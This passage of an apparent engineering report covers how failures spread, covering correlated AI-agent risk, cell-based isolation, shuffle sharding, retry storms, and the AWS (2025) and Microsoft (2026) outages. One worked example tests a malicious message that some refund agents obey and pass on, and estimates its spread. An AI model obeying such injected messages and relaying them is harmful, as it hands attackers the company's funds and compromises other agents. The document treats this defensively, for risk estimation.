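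A simulation of 2,048 agents gave 0.752, which confirms the algebra. The result is not evidence about real agents, because the simulated agents followed the same assumptions as the formula.

Using different models may not remove the floor if agents copy one another more when conditions are bad. Nagaraj and Lee give an example in which agents share no model but respond to their peers six times as strongly under stress. The average loss in the worst 5% of cases is 0.29 units, compared with 0.17 overall. Nobody has tested whether real agents behave like this. The paper cites an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which AI agents without special instructions followed the crowd less than financial professionals had, but the experiment didn't put the agents under stress.

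Attackers choose their targets, so the probability of an attack may rise with the blast radius. Breaking into a shared model takes about as much effort whether ten agents use it or ten thousand, but the damage grows with the number of agents. If attackers therefore prefer popular components, an estimate that assumes a fixed probability of attack will be too low for those components. Records of past incidents also provide little evidence about the few attackers who want to cause as much damage as possible, because most attackers want money and choose easier targets.

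### Harm that nobody can undo

Nagaraj and Lee argue that monitoring can't reduce the chance of an irreversible event. Suppose a company's agents have a 1% chance each year of sending a ruinous payment that nobody can recall. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such payment is about 10%. With extra monitors, the company would learn of the payment sooner, but the money would already be gone. To lower that chance, the company has to remove the agents' ability to make such payments or put a barrier in front of it.

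The conclusion follows almost directly from the assumptions that the payment is instantaneous and that no check can stop it on the way. Nagaraj and Lee acknowledge that monitoring reduces the harm if reviewers can block some harmful payments before they go out. They classify a compulsory delay or confirmation step as prevention, because it changes what the agent can do by itself. Some of the disagreement over prevention and detection is therefore about terminology, and the practical difference is whether a control acts before or after the action becomes irreversible.

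Even good review may leave too much risk when an agent does a lot of work. In the simulation of the customer service agent, reviewers stopped 90% of the harmful actions they examined, but they couldn't examine everything. The chance of an irreversible loss fell no lower than about 6.6 in 10,000 sessions. At a million sessions a year, that would be about 660 losses.

Nagaraj and Lee go further and argue that better detection can increase irreversible harm, because attackers move to routes where monitors can't detect them. Their model assumes that the attacker has a fixed amount of effort and uses all of it. A real attacker who met better defences might give up or choose another company, so this prediction is much less certain than the point about instant payments.

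### Why firms may spend too little on prevention

A company that pays for prevention also protects the firms it might otherwise infect, but those firms don't pay it for that protection. Suppose a compromise at a supplier has a 20% chance of spreading to each of ten customers, and every firm hit loses the same amount. Preventing one compromise then saves an average of 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3 losses across the supplier and its customers, only one of which is the supplier's own.

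In Nagaraj and Lee's model, where each additional unit of prevention costs more than the last, this supplier would buy a third of the prevention that would be best for the whole group. Their general formula counts every firm that trouble could reach through any chain of links, giving less weight to longer chains. The firms best placed to spread trouble have the largest shortfall.

They conclude that regulators should require a minimum level of prevention, set higher for firms with greater reach. Voluntary agreements wouldn't help in the model, since each firm's cheapest choice is the same whatever the others do. But the model assumes a supplier bears none of its customers' losses. A supplier that had to compensate customers, or expected them to leave, would have reason to spend more on prevention. The argument for regulation is therefore strongest where contracts limit what a supplier owes,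 or where customers can't tell which supplier caused the damage.

All of Nagaraj and Lee's numbers are illustrative. They admit that the most important quantity, the chance of a failure that hits everyone, is the hardest to measure, because a company may have seen one such event or none. The formulas can still show whether risk rises or falls when a company adds a supplier or cuts a link.

### Writing the estimate down

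A usable estimate gives the share of the system that would be affected, how long the failure or attack would last, and how much of the harm would be irreversible. Each should be a range, with a note on what makes it uncertain. The probability should be listed separately so that a low probability doesn't obscure a large reach.

Suppose a company has 400 AI agents that issue refunds, in four groups of 100 that can't exchange messages. Six agents read each message. The company sends a malicious test message to 50 agents, and six of the 50, or 12%, obey it and pass it on. Each compromised agent would then compromise an average of R = 6 × 0.12 = 0.72 others, and the expected outbreak is 1/(1 − 0.72), or between three and four agents.

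That single figure is misleading, because six out of 50 is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 25%. R could therefore be as low as 0.3 or as high as 1.5. If R is 1.5, a large outbreak would reach about 58 of the 100 agents in a group. Suppose also that each agent can pay out $1,000 before a person has to approve more, that staff need up to an hour to notice the problem, and that replacing the affected agents takes two to eight hours.

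| | Low | High | If one password opens all four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents affected | 1 or 2 (under 1%) | 58 (about 15%) | 400 (100%) |
| Duration | 2 hours | 9 hours | Unknown |
| Money nobody can recover | up to $2,000 | $58,000 | $400,000 |

If the company's map marks the passwords as "unknown", the estimate should include the right-hand column. The company's agents may also deal with agents at other organisations, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that trouble can then arrive by routes the company neither sees nor controls.

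A clean record narrows the range less than people tend to expect. If the groups have gone 60 months without a shared failure, the true rate could still be as high as 5% a month, because a system with that rate has about a one in twenty chance of going that long without one. Test results have limits too, since a real attacker would keep trying new messages until one worked better than those the company tested.

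More tests would narrow the range for R. If 60 out of 500 agents passed the message on, the rate would still be 12%, but R would probably lie between 0.55 and 0.9, with an expected outbreak of two to ten agents. The company could instead cut the number of readers per message from six to three. Even at the pessimistic rate of 25%, R would then be 0.75 and the expected outbreak four agents.

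## Dividing a system into isolated cells

Shipbuilders divide a hull with watertight walls called bulkheads, so that a hole in one compartment floods only that compartment. Software engineers get a similar effect by dividing a service's users among cells, the independent copies described earlier. The division between two cells is called an isolation boundary, and failures are meant not to cross it. If users are split evenly among ten cells, a fault confined to one cell affects a tenth of the users.

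AWS's *Reducing the Scope of Impact with Cell-Based Architecture* (2024) suggests asking whether it is better for all customers to have 5% of their requests fail, or for 5% of customers to have every request fail. If requests can be repeated, spreading the failures across all customers is often better, because one retry cuts the failure rate to 0.25% when failures are independent. But if 5% of requests fail, a page that needs a hundred separate requests to succeed would almost never load, so it is better to confine the failures to a few customers.

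### Building a cell-based service

Suppose a company sells invoicing software to small businesses and wants to run it in ten cells. It needs a partition key, the piece of information in each request that determines which cell handles the request. The customer's account number is a good choice, because nearly every request includes it and most work involves only one account. Partitioning by invoice date would scatter each customer's invoices across all ten cells, so losing one cell would affect every customer.

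The company then needs a rule for assigning account numbers to cells. A table with a row for every customer gives it full control, but the table is large and every request depends on it. The company could instead scramble the account number, divide by ten and use the remainder as the cell number. That works well until it adds an eleventh cell and starts dividing by eleven. Only one customer in eleven then stays in the same cell, and about 909,000 have to move.

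AWS describes a compromise in which a formula sorts customers into tens of thousands of permanent groups, and a much smaller table records which cell each group is in. To fill an eleventh cell, the company moves one group in eleven, or about 91,000 customers. AWS also recommends keeping a short list of exceptions, so engineers can put a troublesome customer in a cell of its own.

Each cell gets its own servers, database and file storage. AWS encourages customers to give each cell a separate cloud account too, because it sets many usage limits per account. GitLab, which hosts software projects, has adopted the rule "cell-local by default" in its *Cells* design. Engineers who want cells to share a service have to document a good reason.

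A router in front of the cells reads the account number in each request and forwards the request to the right cell. The router should do nothing else, since every cell depends on it. AWS's *REL10-BP04 Use bulkhead architectures to limit scope of impact* (2022) warns that complicated rules for finding the right cell only shift a service's problem to the component that applies them. The router can keep the table that maps accounts to cells in memory, so it keeps working when the control plane, which creates cells and moves customers between them, is down.

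GitLab's *Cells* design shows how much cells may still have to share. Its Topology Service records which cell each customer is in and prevents two cells from giving out the same username. It also assigns each cell a range of ID numbers, with the first trillion going to the existing system and 100 billion to each new cell. A cell can then number its own records independently, but it has to contact the Topology Service before it can accept a new username. *Cells* acknowledges that the service is a single point of failure and limits the risk by giving it few features and a highly available database.

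Cells shouldn't call one another. If cell 3 has to wait for an answer from cell 7, trouble in cell 7 slows cell 3. Some work involves two cells, such as sending an invoice from one customer to another. AWS suggests sending these requests back through the router, and GitLab's *Protocells* (2026) requires work that spans several customer organisations to go through the public interface that outside programs use. Both approaches make the traffic easier to control, but cell 3 still depends on cell 7. The invoicing company could remove most of that dependence by having cell 3 save the invoice and deliver it when cell 7 is available.

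Engineers next set a maximum size for a cell. They send a test cell more and more work until it fails, and set the limit well below that point. When the existing cells approach the limit, the company adds another. The limit has to be high enough for the largest customer, or the company needs a way to split that customer's work across cells, for example by branch office.

The company will also have to move customers between cells, because some will outgrow their neighbours. AWS gives four steps:

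1. Copy the customer's data to the new cell, while the old copy remains the official one.
2. Make the new copy official.
3. Redirect any requests that still arrive at the old cell.
4. Delete the old copy.

When a company moves a customer to a new cell, changes made after the data is copied but before the switch, such as a recorded payment, may never reach the new cell. The company can block changes for a few minutes or keep copying them across until the switch. GitLab's *Cells* (2024) allows some downtime for each customer at first, and calls for practice runs and a way to move customers back. AWS (2025) recommends regularly moving test accounts between cells, which shows whether the migration tool still works before a real customer needs it.

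### Zones and regions

Cloud companies offer larger, ready-made boundaries, such as the availability zones described earlier. A region is a geographical area containing several zones. A company can put each cell inside one zone or spread each cell over several.

Suppose a service has twelve cells in a region with three zones. If each cell is in a single zone, losing a zone stops four cells and cuts off a third of the users. If every cell has servers in all three zones, losing a zone removes a third of each cell's servers, and the cells can keep working if the remaining servers can handle the load. However, a zone that is only partly broken may then disrupt all twelve cells. AWS suggests spreading each cell across several zones unless the service lets its own customers choose a zone.

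The messaging company Slack had a partial failure of this kind on 30 June 2021. A faulty network link made one zone's connections to the others unreliable for 48 minutes, then for another nine minutes later that day. Computers inside the zone could still reach one another, so which systems appeared to be working depended on whether a computer was inside or outside the zone. Loading a Slack channel can involve hundreds of internal requests, and these went to servers in every zone, so the fault caused errors well beyond the zone where it began.

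Over about the next year and a half, Slack rearranged its most important services so that each one communicates only with services in its own zone. If a zone has problems, engineers can shift its traffic to the others in steps as small as 1%, without first finding the cause. Their goal was to be able to move as much traffic as possible within five minutes. Slack still can't confine some services to a zone, and each change to its main database requires one particular server to be available.

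Slack calls its zones cells, but unlike the invoicing company's cells, they don't have permanent groups of users. Slack can therefore move users out of a failing zone, which AWS's cells don't do by themselves. This requires spare capacity, because if one of three equal zones closes, each of the other two has to handle 50% more work.

Separate regions protect against larger failures, including some that affect every zone in a region, such as the October 2025 AWS disruption described in the next section. But they are harder to use, because data takes longer to travel between them. A service can wait for a distant copy to confirm each change, which makes it slower, or carry on without waiting and risk losing the latest changes.

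The gaming company Roblox had only one active data centre when a small fault grew into a 73-hour outage in October 2021. Roblox (2023) says it then built a second data centre in another region as a standby and began building cells inside both. Switching to the standby would take several hours, so Roblox hopes to eventually run both centres at once.

### Many small cells or a few large ones

With a hundred equal cells instead of ten, a failure in one cell affects 1% of users instead of 10%, and smaller cells are cheaper to test at full load. But each cell needs its own spare servers. AWS notes that an application with 30 servers could keep the same 30 after dividing them into cells, but this works only if the servers have enough spare capacity. The table shows this for a service in which every cell must survive the loss of one server.

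| Cells | Users in each cell | Usable capacity of 30 servers | Servers needed to do the work of 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 29 | 30 |
| 5 | 20% | 25 | 35 |
| 10 | 10% | 20 | 40 |
| 15 | 6.7% | 15 | 45 |

Each additional cell needs one more spare server. This matters a lot to a service with 30 servers, but very little to Roblox, whose cells contain about 1,400 machines each. Small cells are cheaper if a company wants to keep an empty cell ready as a replacement, since one spare cell adds 10% to the cost of ten cells but only 1% to the cost of a hundred.

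More cells also mean more copies to update, repair and watch. If one cell in a hundred stops working, the error rate for the whole service rises by only about one percentage point, which engineers could easily miss, so they need to measure each cell separately. They also need software to do routine work on all the cells.

Cells with equal numbers of users can have very different workloads. GitLab found that its 1,000 busiest top-level accounts used about 67% of its database time. If several of the busiest accounts ended up in one cell, that cell could overload while others were lightly used, and its failure would interrupt a disproportionate amount of work. A company can give a very large customer a dedicated cell, and AWS reports that a surprising number of customers will pay for one.

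Features that need data from every cell become less reliable as the number of cells grows. Suppose the invoicing company offers a search that covers all its customers, and each cell works 99.9% of the time. If the cells fail independently, all of them are working about 99% of the time when there are ten, but only about 90% of the time when there are one hundred. The company could let the search return incomplete results when a cell is down. Or it could copy all the data into a central database, but then an attacker who broke into that database could take every customer's data.

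GitLab decided that its Topology Service would not combine information from the cells, because that would make the service much more complicated. A feature such as a catalogue of every customer's published components therefore needs another way to collect its data.

A few cells are usually enough for a small company. Going from one cell to ten cuts the share of users affected by a contained failure from 100% to 10%, while going from ten to a hundred cuts it by only nine more percentage points. That further reduction may still be worth paying for if the users are banks or hospitals.

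### Converting an existing service

AWS recommends treating the existing system as the first cell, putting a router in front of it and gradually moving customers to new cells. This avoids replacing everything at once, but the old system remains a very large cell until most customers have moved.

Roblox couldn't shut down while it moved to cells, and it didn't have tens of thousands of idle machines. So it built its first cells from machines it had bought for future growth, moved work onto them, then wiped the freed machines and used them to build more cells. By December 2023, cells handled over 70% of its back-end traffic at peak times. Roblox expected the work to last through 2024 and perhaps into 2025, and Roblox (2025) still described a transition to cells that June.

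Roblox reports that its reliability work added 125 million hours of use a month in the first half of 2023, compared with the first half of 2022. By then it had also built the second data centre and made other changes, so the figure doesn't show how much the cells helped.

GitLab wants cells mainly because its central database is running out of room, though *Protocells Code Yellow Interlock* also lists fault isolation as a benefit. Before any customers could move to a new cell, engineers had to make the routers handle each way of connecting to GitLab. Without support for SSH, a common method of secure connection, those customers couldn't use it to download their code. *Organizations Feature Parity* asks every product team to check that its features, database queries and permissions work within a single organisation.

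In late 2025, GitLab's tool for moving customers supported 6 of 14 types of data, according to its *FY26-Q4 Tenant Scale Weekly Updates*. GitLab's *Draft* (2026), a planning note last updated on 20 February, still listed moving the first inactive accounts as future work. GitLab's documents are therefore good evidence of how much work cells require, but they can't show how well its cells contain failures.

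Slack, Roblox and GitLab described their own projects, and none of their accounts compares the number and size of outages before and after the change. The accounts do show that companies other than AWS consider cells worth years of work. The case that cells reduce the damage from a contained fault rests mostly on arithmetic, which is sound as long as faults don't spread between cells.

### Shuffle sharding

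One customer can sometimes bring down a whole cell, for example by sending a request that triggers a bug and crashes any server that handles it. The other customers in the cell then lose service too. Shuffle sharding gives each customer a different combination of servers, with some overlap between combinations, so that fewer other customers lose service.

Suppose a service has eight servers and assigns two to each user, so that the user still has service if one fails. If the servers form four fixed pairs, a user whose requests crash both servers in a pair cuts off everyone assigned to that pair, a quarter of all users.

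Now suppose the service spreads its users evenly over all possible pairs. There are eight choices for the first worker and seven for the second, which makes 56. This counts every pair twice, since workers 1 and 4 are the same pair as workers 4 and 1, so there are 28 pairs. If the bad customer has workers 1 and 4, the pairs divide as follows:

| Crashed workers in the pair | How to count the pairs | Share of users |
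|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1/28 (3.6%) |
| One | 2 crashed × 6 healthy = 12 | 12/28 (42.9%) |
| None | 6 × 5 ÷ 2 = 15 | 15/28 (53.6%) |

Only 3.6% of users lose both workers, compared with 25% under fixed pairs. But the 42.9% who lose one worker keep their service only if their programs retry failed requests on the healthy one. If their programs don't retry and send requests to both workers equally, half of those requests fail. Then 13/28 of users, or 46%, have failed requests, so shuffle sharding without retries can affect more people than fixed pairs.

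Retries must stay within the customer's own pair of workers. If the service sent failed requests to any healthy worker, the bad customer's requests would crash all eight in turn. The healthy workers also need spare capacity. Each worker belongs to seven pairs and normally does half the work of each, or 3.5 units if each pair's work is one unit. After the bad customer's pair crashes, each remaining worker must do all the work of two of its pairs, so its load rises to 4.5 units, an increase of 29%.

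*Shuffle Sharding*, AWS's original article on the method, compares it to dealing hands from a pack of cards. It gives the reduced impact as 1/56 because it counts each pair of workers twice. A later article by the same engineer gives the correct figure, 1/28. The original also gives an impact of 1/1,680 when each customer has four of the eight workers, but the figure should be 1/70 because there are only 70 different sets of four.

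Giving each user four workers would be a poor choice for such a small service anyway. Only one user in 70 would lose all four workers, but 68 would lose between one and three, and the four surviving workers would have to do nearly all the work. The method is much more effective when there are many workers and each user is assigned a small fraction of them.

AWS invented shuffle sharding for Route 53, its DNS service, which has to withstand attacks that flood a customer's domain with traffic. Enough filtering equipment to protect every domain would have cost tens of millions of dollars. As AWS explains, Route 53 instead has 2,048 virtual name servers and assigns four to each domain. That allows about 730 billion combinations, and AWS chooses them so that no two domains share more than two servers.

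If one domain's four servers fail, every other domain still has at least two. With random assignment, more than 99% of other domains would share none of the four. DNS suits this method because programs that look up names usually try another server if one doesn't answer. Because the servers are virtual, the isolation also depends on which of them share a physical machine or network link.

After reading AWS's article, Grafana Labs added shuffle sharding to Cortex, a database for measurements from computer systems. Cortex normally spreads each customer's work over all its servers, which balances the load well but allows one customer to exhaust the memory of every server. Cortex's *Shuffle Sharding* presents the method as a way to reduce that blast radius, although the load is less evenly balanced. Cortex's use of the method shows that it is useful outside AWS, but isn't an independent measurement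 of how well it works.

Shuffle sharding is harder for services that store data, because each of a user's workers needs an up-to-date copy. Brooker and colleagues do something similar with their tiny databases. Each database has copies on seven servers, and the control plane tries to give every server a different mix of databases. If a bad request crashes the software on all seven servers, only one database should lose service.

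Brooker and colleagues call each tiny database a cell, even though many of them share a server. AWS's later guidance forbids such sharing and recommends shuffle sharding only inside a cell. Anyone judging whether a system is properly divided therefore has to check what its "cells" share.

### What cells cannot contain

Ten cells limit a failure to a tenth of users only if nothing outside the cells fails. A router with a bad routing table can send every user to the wrong cell even when all ten cells are working. If every cell needs the same database, login service or AI model, its failure can also stop them all. AWS says it didn't intend cells to protect against failures of dependencies.

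Cells that look separate can still fail together if they share a central store of settings. Slack configured its servers with a tool called Chef and used one set of production settings for all of them. Even when existing servers weren't updating, each new server immediately picked up the latest settings, so one bad change could break hundreds of servers as they started. Slack replaced the single set with six and assigned each server to one based on its availability zone.

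Cells also need separate credentials, as segmented networks do, and a later section covers how to divide those credentials. A faulty release affects every cell if engineers install it in all of them at once, so they update a few cells first.

Engineers can find such connections by using the dependency map to list everything each cell needs. Anything on all ten lists could still affect every user. They should repeat this after adding features, because a feature that sends even one request to another cell can reconnect the two.

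Recovery can also spread a fault from one cell to another. Roblox wants to send traffic from a broken cell to healthy ones, but a request that crashed the first cell could then crash the next, and so on. Roblox's engineers wrote that they needed a way to detect and block such requests while still moving the harmless ones.

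## Stopping a failure from passing between components

Enough ordinary requests can crash server after server, just as a harmful request can, because the remaining servers have to take on the work of the failed ones.

Suppose a load balancer distributes 850 requests a second evenly among ten servers, each of which can handle 100 a second. Each server normally receives 85. When some servers fail, the load balancer sends the same requests to fewer servers.

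| Servers still working | Requests a second for each |
|---|---|
| 10 | 85 |
| 9 | 94 |
| 8 | 106 |
| 7 | 121 |
| 4 | 213 |
| 1 | 850 |

The service can lose one server without trouble. If it loses two, the other eight receive more requests than they can handle. If each answers 100 requests a second and refuses the rest, 94% of requests still succeed. If overloaded servers instead run out of memory and crash, each crash leaves more work for the others, and soon all of them are down and every request fails.

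### Why overload can outlast its cause

A client, such as a phone app or another service, usually repeats a request that gets no answer. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) gives the example of a system that can handle about 300 requests a second and normally receives 280. Something slows it down, the clients time out, and each sends its request again, so the system now receives 560 requests a second.

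Suppose the slowdown left 3,000 requests in the queue. A new request takes ten seconds to reach the front, but clients wait only two seconds for an answer. Without retries, the queue would shrink by 20 requests a second and clear in two and a half minutes. With retries, it grows by 260 a second. The system is working at full speed, but almost all of its answers arrive after the clients have given up.

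Researchers call this a metastable failure, which *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) defines as a temporary failure whose effects continue after its cause has gone. The size of the disturbance affects whether a system recovers. In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (2026), a simulated system recovers by itself from one surge in demand but stays overloaded after another. A loss of capacity can also trigger the failure, even without an increase in demand.

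*Cancellation Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that Huang and colleagues collected 22 metastable failures from 11 organisations, and that retries sustained more than half of them. They searched specifically for these failures, so we can't tell from their collection how common such failures are. But they found that at least four of 15 major AWS outages in a decade were metastable.

*Cancellation Is Not Enough* produced such a failure in the software that runs an AI model. After a burst of requests ended, new requests arrived at only 60% of the rate the software could handle, but retries kept refilling its queue, so it still hadn't recovered twelve minutes later.

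### Defences and their costs

A timeout limits how long a caller waits for an answer. Suppose a shop's website can have 100 payment requests in progress at once, and each normally takes a tenth of a second, so the site can process 1,000 payments a second. If the payment company stops answering and the site waits 30 seconds each time, it gets through about three requests a second. With a one-second timeout, it gets through 100 a second. The payments still fail, but customers find out quickly. If the timeout is too short, the caller abandons requests that were about to succeed and may then repeat them.

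Limiting retries prevents callers from multiplying the load. *Cancellation Is Not Enough* notes that Google's guidance for its engineers and the networking programs Finagle and Envoy cap retries at a share of ordinary requests. The allowed retries have to fit within the server's spare capacity. In the example with 280 requests a second, a 10% allowance would bring the load to 308, more than the system can handle, while a 5% allowance would bring it to 294.

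Retries also multiply when several layers of a system make them. If a website, the service it contacts and that service's database client each try three times, one click can cause 27 requests to the database. Engineers therefore usually let only one layer retry, and add random delays so that clients don't all retry at the same moment. With fewer retries, some requests fail that would have succeeded on another attempt.

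A circuit breaker is code in the caller that stops sending requests to a service when too many have failed. After a pause it lets a few through, and if they succeed, normal traffic resumes. The pause gives the service time to recover, but it also blocks requests that would have worked. Suppose a database is split into ten cells, each serving a tenth of users, and the breaker trips when 5% of all requests fail. If one cell breaks, the breaker cuts off all ten, and the failure spreads to every user. A separate breaker for each cell avoids this.

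With load shedding, an overloaded server refuses some requests immediately so that it can answer the others in time. Somebody has to decide in advance which requests to refuse. A bank, for example, might keep accepting card payments and turn away requests for old statements. A server can also answer the newest requests first, since the senders of the oldest have probably given up, but some clients that are still waiting may then never get an answer. Refusing a request also takes a little processing, so a server that sheds load will still fail if enough requests arrive.

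Spare capacity lets a service absorb failures without refusing any users. If a service has N equal servers and must survive the loss of k of them, each server can use at most (N − k)/N of its capacity in normal operation. Ten servers that must survive two failures can run at up to 80%. The ten in the earlier example ran at 85%, so they needed an eleventh server to survive losing two.

AWS's rule that running machines must survive a control plane failure is an example of static stability, in which a service keeps working with the servers, settings and addresses it already has. Suppose a service needs six servers and has two in each of three zones. If a zone fails, the service has to start two more elsewhere, probably while many other customers are trying to do the same. With three servers in each zone, it would still have six and wouldn't need to start any, but running nine servers instead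 of six costs 50% more.

### Failing stale, open or closed

A service often needs an answer from another service, such as the current price of a product or whether a user may open a file. When the answer doesn't arrive, the first service can do one of three things.

| Behaviour | What the service does | Usually suitable for | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fail stale | Uses the last good answer | Server addresses, product descriptions | The answer may be wrong by now |
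| Fail open | Continues without the check | Spam filters, usage limits | Attackers may disable the check on purpose |
| Fail closed | Refuses the request | Large payments, access to private records | An outage of the check stops everything behind it |

The term "open" is confusing because an open circuit breaker blocks requests, as an open electrical switch stops current, while a service that fails open lets requests through.

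Failing stale is safe when an old answer does little harm, and engineers can limit the harm by setting a maximum age for saved answers. If an office door keeps a copy of the staff list for up to an hour, people can still get in during a short outage of the login service, but someone the company has just dismissed can also get in for up to an hour. That is probably acceptable for a canteen door, but it may not be for the system that sends payments.

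Letting requests through when a check fails (failing open) is safe only if skipping the check would do less harm than an outage, even when an attacker causes the failure. A spam filter that fails open lets in some junk mail, but a fraud check that does so gives thieves a reason to overload it. A company could combine failing open with failing closed by approving small payments and refusing large ones when its fraud check is down.

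Failing closed protects data and money, but it makes the check a shared dependency of everything it guards. Failing closed can also be dangerous. A hospital's records system may harm patients if it refuses every doctor during a login outage, so it needs some form of emergency access.

### Amazon's DynamoDB disruption of October 2025

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* describes how one fault set off several others. The disruption began on the night of 19 October 2025 (Pacific time) in DynamoDB, a database service that many other AWS services use.

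| Service in trouble | Began | Ended |
|---|---|---|
| DynamoDB | 11:48 p.m. | 2:40 a.m. |
| EC2, which rents out virtual machines | 11:48 p.m. | 1:50 p.m. |
| Network Load Balancer | 5:30 a.m. | 2:09 p.m. |

DynamoDB spreads its traffic over a very large number of load balancers, and their addresses keep changing. A program called the DNS Planner regularly writes a new plan that sets out which load balancers to use. Three copies of another program, the DNS Enactor, put the plans into effect. Each copy runs in a different availability zone, so the loss of a zone won't stop the updates. That night, two of the copies interfered with each other:

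1. The first Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use, then ran into unusually long delays while applying it.
2. Meanwhile the Planner produced many newer plans. A second Enactor applied the newest and began deleting very old ones.
3. The first Enactor, whose check was now out of date, replaced the new plan for DynamoDB's main address in the region with its old one.
4. The second Enactor deleted that old plan, which removed every address from the record.

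This is a race condition, a bug that appears only when events happen in a particular order. DynamoDB's servers were still there, but programs that looked up its address got an empty answer. The deletion also left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair, so engineers had to fix it by hand. They restored the DNS records at 2:25 a.m., and customers regained access over the next fifteen minutes as their computers discarded the old answers.

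EC2 remained impaired after DynamoDB was repaired. The program that manages EC2's physical servers has to check in with each one every few minutes to renew a lease, and it needs DynamoDB to do so. During the outage the leases gradually expired, and EC2 can't start a new virtual machine on a server without one. When DynamoDB returned, the program tried to renew leases across the whole region, but there were so many that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue.

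AWS had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m. engineers limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the computers that ran the program, which emptied their queues. By 5:28 every server had a lease again. This worked because it reduced the load to less than the program could handle, which waiting had not done.

The delay had also created a backlog of hours of changes in the system that distributes network settings, which each new virtual machine needs before it can communicate. From 5:30 the health checks for Network Load Balancer, a service that distributes customers' traffic, were testing machines whose settings hadn't arrived. Machines failed a check, passed the next and failed again. This switching overloaded the health checks, and the resulting delays triggered an automatic failover that took healthy capacity out of service. At 9:36 engineers turned off the failover,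 and the connection errors stopped.

Removing a machine that fails its health check makes sense when one machine in a hundred fails. When a large share fail at once, the checks are quite likely at fault, and removing the machines does more harm than keeping them. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when failed checks trigger a failover. It also plans to test how EC2 recovers its leases and to limit incoming work based on queue length.

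The failure in EC2's control plane did not spread to its data plane. Virtual machines that were already running stayed healthy throughout, even though customers couldn't reliably start new ones for hours. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies, though changes took longer to reach them.

Availability zones gave DynamoDB no protection, because the Enactors in all three zones edited the same record. AWS uses a single plan for each region because this makes capacity easier to manage. The failure also affected other regions, because a defect made Redshift, a service for analysing large datasets, contact a login service in Northern Virginia from every region. For about an hour and a half, Redshift customers around the world couldn't run queries with their usual AWS credentials, although those with local Redshift accounts could.

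Some Redshift systems in Northern Virginia failed for a different reason. When their credentials expired, an automatic process tried to replace the machines they ran on, but EC2 couldn't start the replacements. The control plane's failure could therefore still affect running machines if something tried to replace them. The last of these systems returned at 4:05 a.m. on 21 October, more than a day after engineers had repaired the DNS record.

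AWS designed its Support Center, where customers report problems, to fail open if a system that held account information stopped responding. The Support Center switched to another region as planned, but the account system returned invalid answers. The Support Center accepted them as valid and shut out legitimate customers. A service that fails open or stale needs to recognise bad answers as well as missing ones. This is hard for a permissions check because a wrong refusal can look exactly like a correct one.

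### Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026

Connections to Exchange Online, Microsoft's e-mail service, pass through servers that Microsoft calls its network gateway. In July 2026 Microsoft installed a Windows fix made for these servers. The fix contained a defect but ran for more than three months without trouble. Under heavy load, the defect made tasks inside each server wait for one another until the server stopped responding. The problem was worse on machines with more processor cores, and Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that Microsoft had concentrated its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores.

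Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that exposed the defect: planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved onto the Exchange gateway, and North American demand was at its peak. Microsoft says the gateway could normally have handled all three together. Its preliminary report had instead attributed the lost capacity, nearly 14% of the servers, to an unrelated problem the day before. Losing 14% of the servers adds about 16% to the load on the rest, before counting the traffic from Teams.

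When gateway servers stopped responding, Microsoft's traffic management system sent their users to healthy servers, which then developed the same problem. Within two hours, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive. If 80% of a service's servers fail and its traffic stays the same, each remaining server has five times its normal load.

Infoblox's *Anatomy of a Cascading Failure* (2026) tracked the collapse using traffic records from broadband providers. Exchange traffic fell first in Santiago and Chicago, at 17:33 and 17:34 UTC. It fell in most of the United States and Canada within eight minutes, and in London, Brazil and India by 17:52. An hour after the collapse began, total Exchange traffic was down 84%.

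Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) reports that engineers got a high-priority alert at about 16:20 UTC, after isolated servers had begun to fail. They took until about 19:20 to establish that the remaining servers were overloaded because other servers were missing, not because demand had risen. The two causes were hard to tell apart because they look much the same on any single surviving server.

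Infoblox's figures show that connection attempts rose to as much as 68% above the normal level for the time of day as phones and e-mail programs kept retrying, while responses fell to 73% below normal. Whenever engineers restarted a server, the waiting traffic overwhelmed it again. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a release couldn't quickly remove a change that was several months old, so engineers wrote an update that restored the earlier Windows code.

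They installed the update on large groups of servers at once, sometimes more than half of a region. Engineers normally release changes to a few servers first, but here a small group would have received all the waiting traffic. In Infoblox's data, traffic starts to return at about 11:20 UTC on 13 November. According to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, Microsoft says the impact ended at 16:10, almost 24 hours after the first alert.

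E-mail tolerates delays better than most services because sending servers keep undelivered messages and try again later. During an outage, Microsoft allowed extra time for incoming messages, and Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) initially reported that none had been lost. However, some never reached their recipients, according to the final report described in Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026).

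Microsoft's two gateway systems are independent and built differently, so Teams, SharePoint and OneDrive could move from the failing one to the other. In Infoblox's data, their traffic kept to its normal daily pattern, though features that relied on Exchange still had trouble. Exchange couldn't move "for scale reasons", according to Microsoft's preliminary report, quoted by Office Watch. The ability to switch gateways had also helped cause the outage, since Teams had moved onto the Exchange gateway about 15 hours earlier.

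The divisions between regions didn't stop the failure from spreading. Microsoft attributed this to "a separate issue" in its preliminary report but didn't explain it. Every gateway server affected by the defect could fail under enough load, so the divisions could help only by keeping one region's traffic out of the others. If each region had accepted, say, no more than 10% extra traffic, many North American users would still have lost their e-mail, but users in Europe and Asia, where it was evening or night, would probably have kept theirs. A limit like this can do harm in ordinary failures, when sending users to another region often keeps them connected.

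### What electricity grids do differently

Electricity grids have used similar defences for much longer, and their operators accept a smaller blackout to avoid a larger one. A grid has to generate, at every moment, as much power as its customers use. If a large power station fails, the frequency of the alternating current drops, and automatic equipment disconnects blocks of customers until supply matches demand. Protective equipment can also open the lines between areas, which splits the grid into islands that supply themselves.

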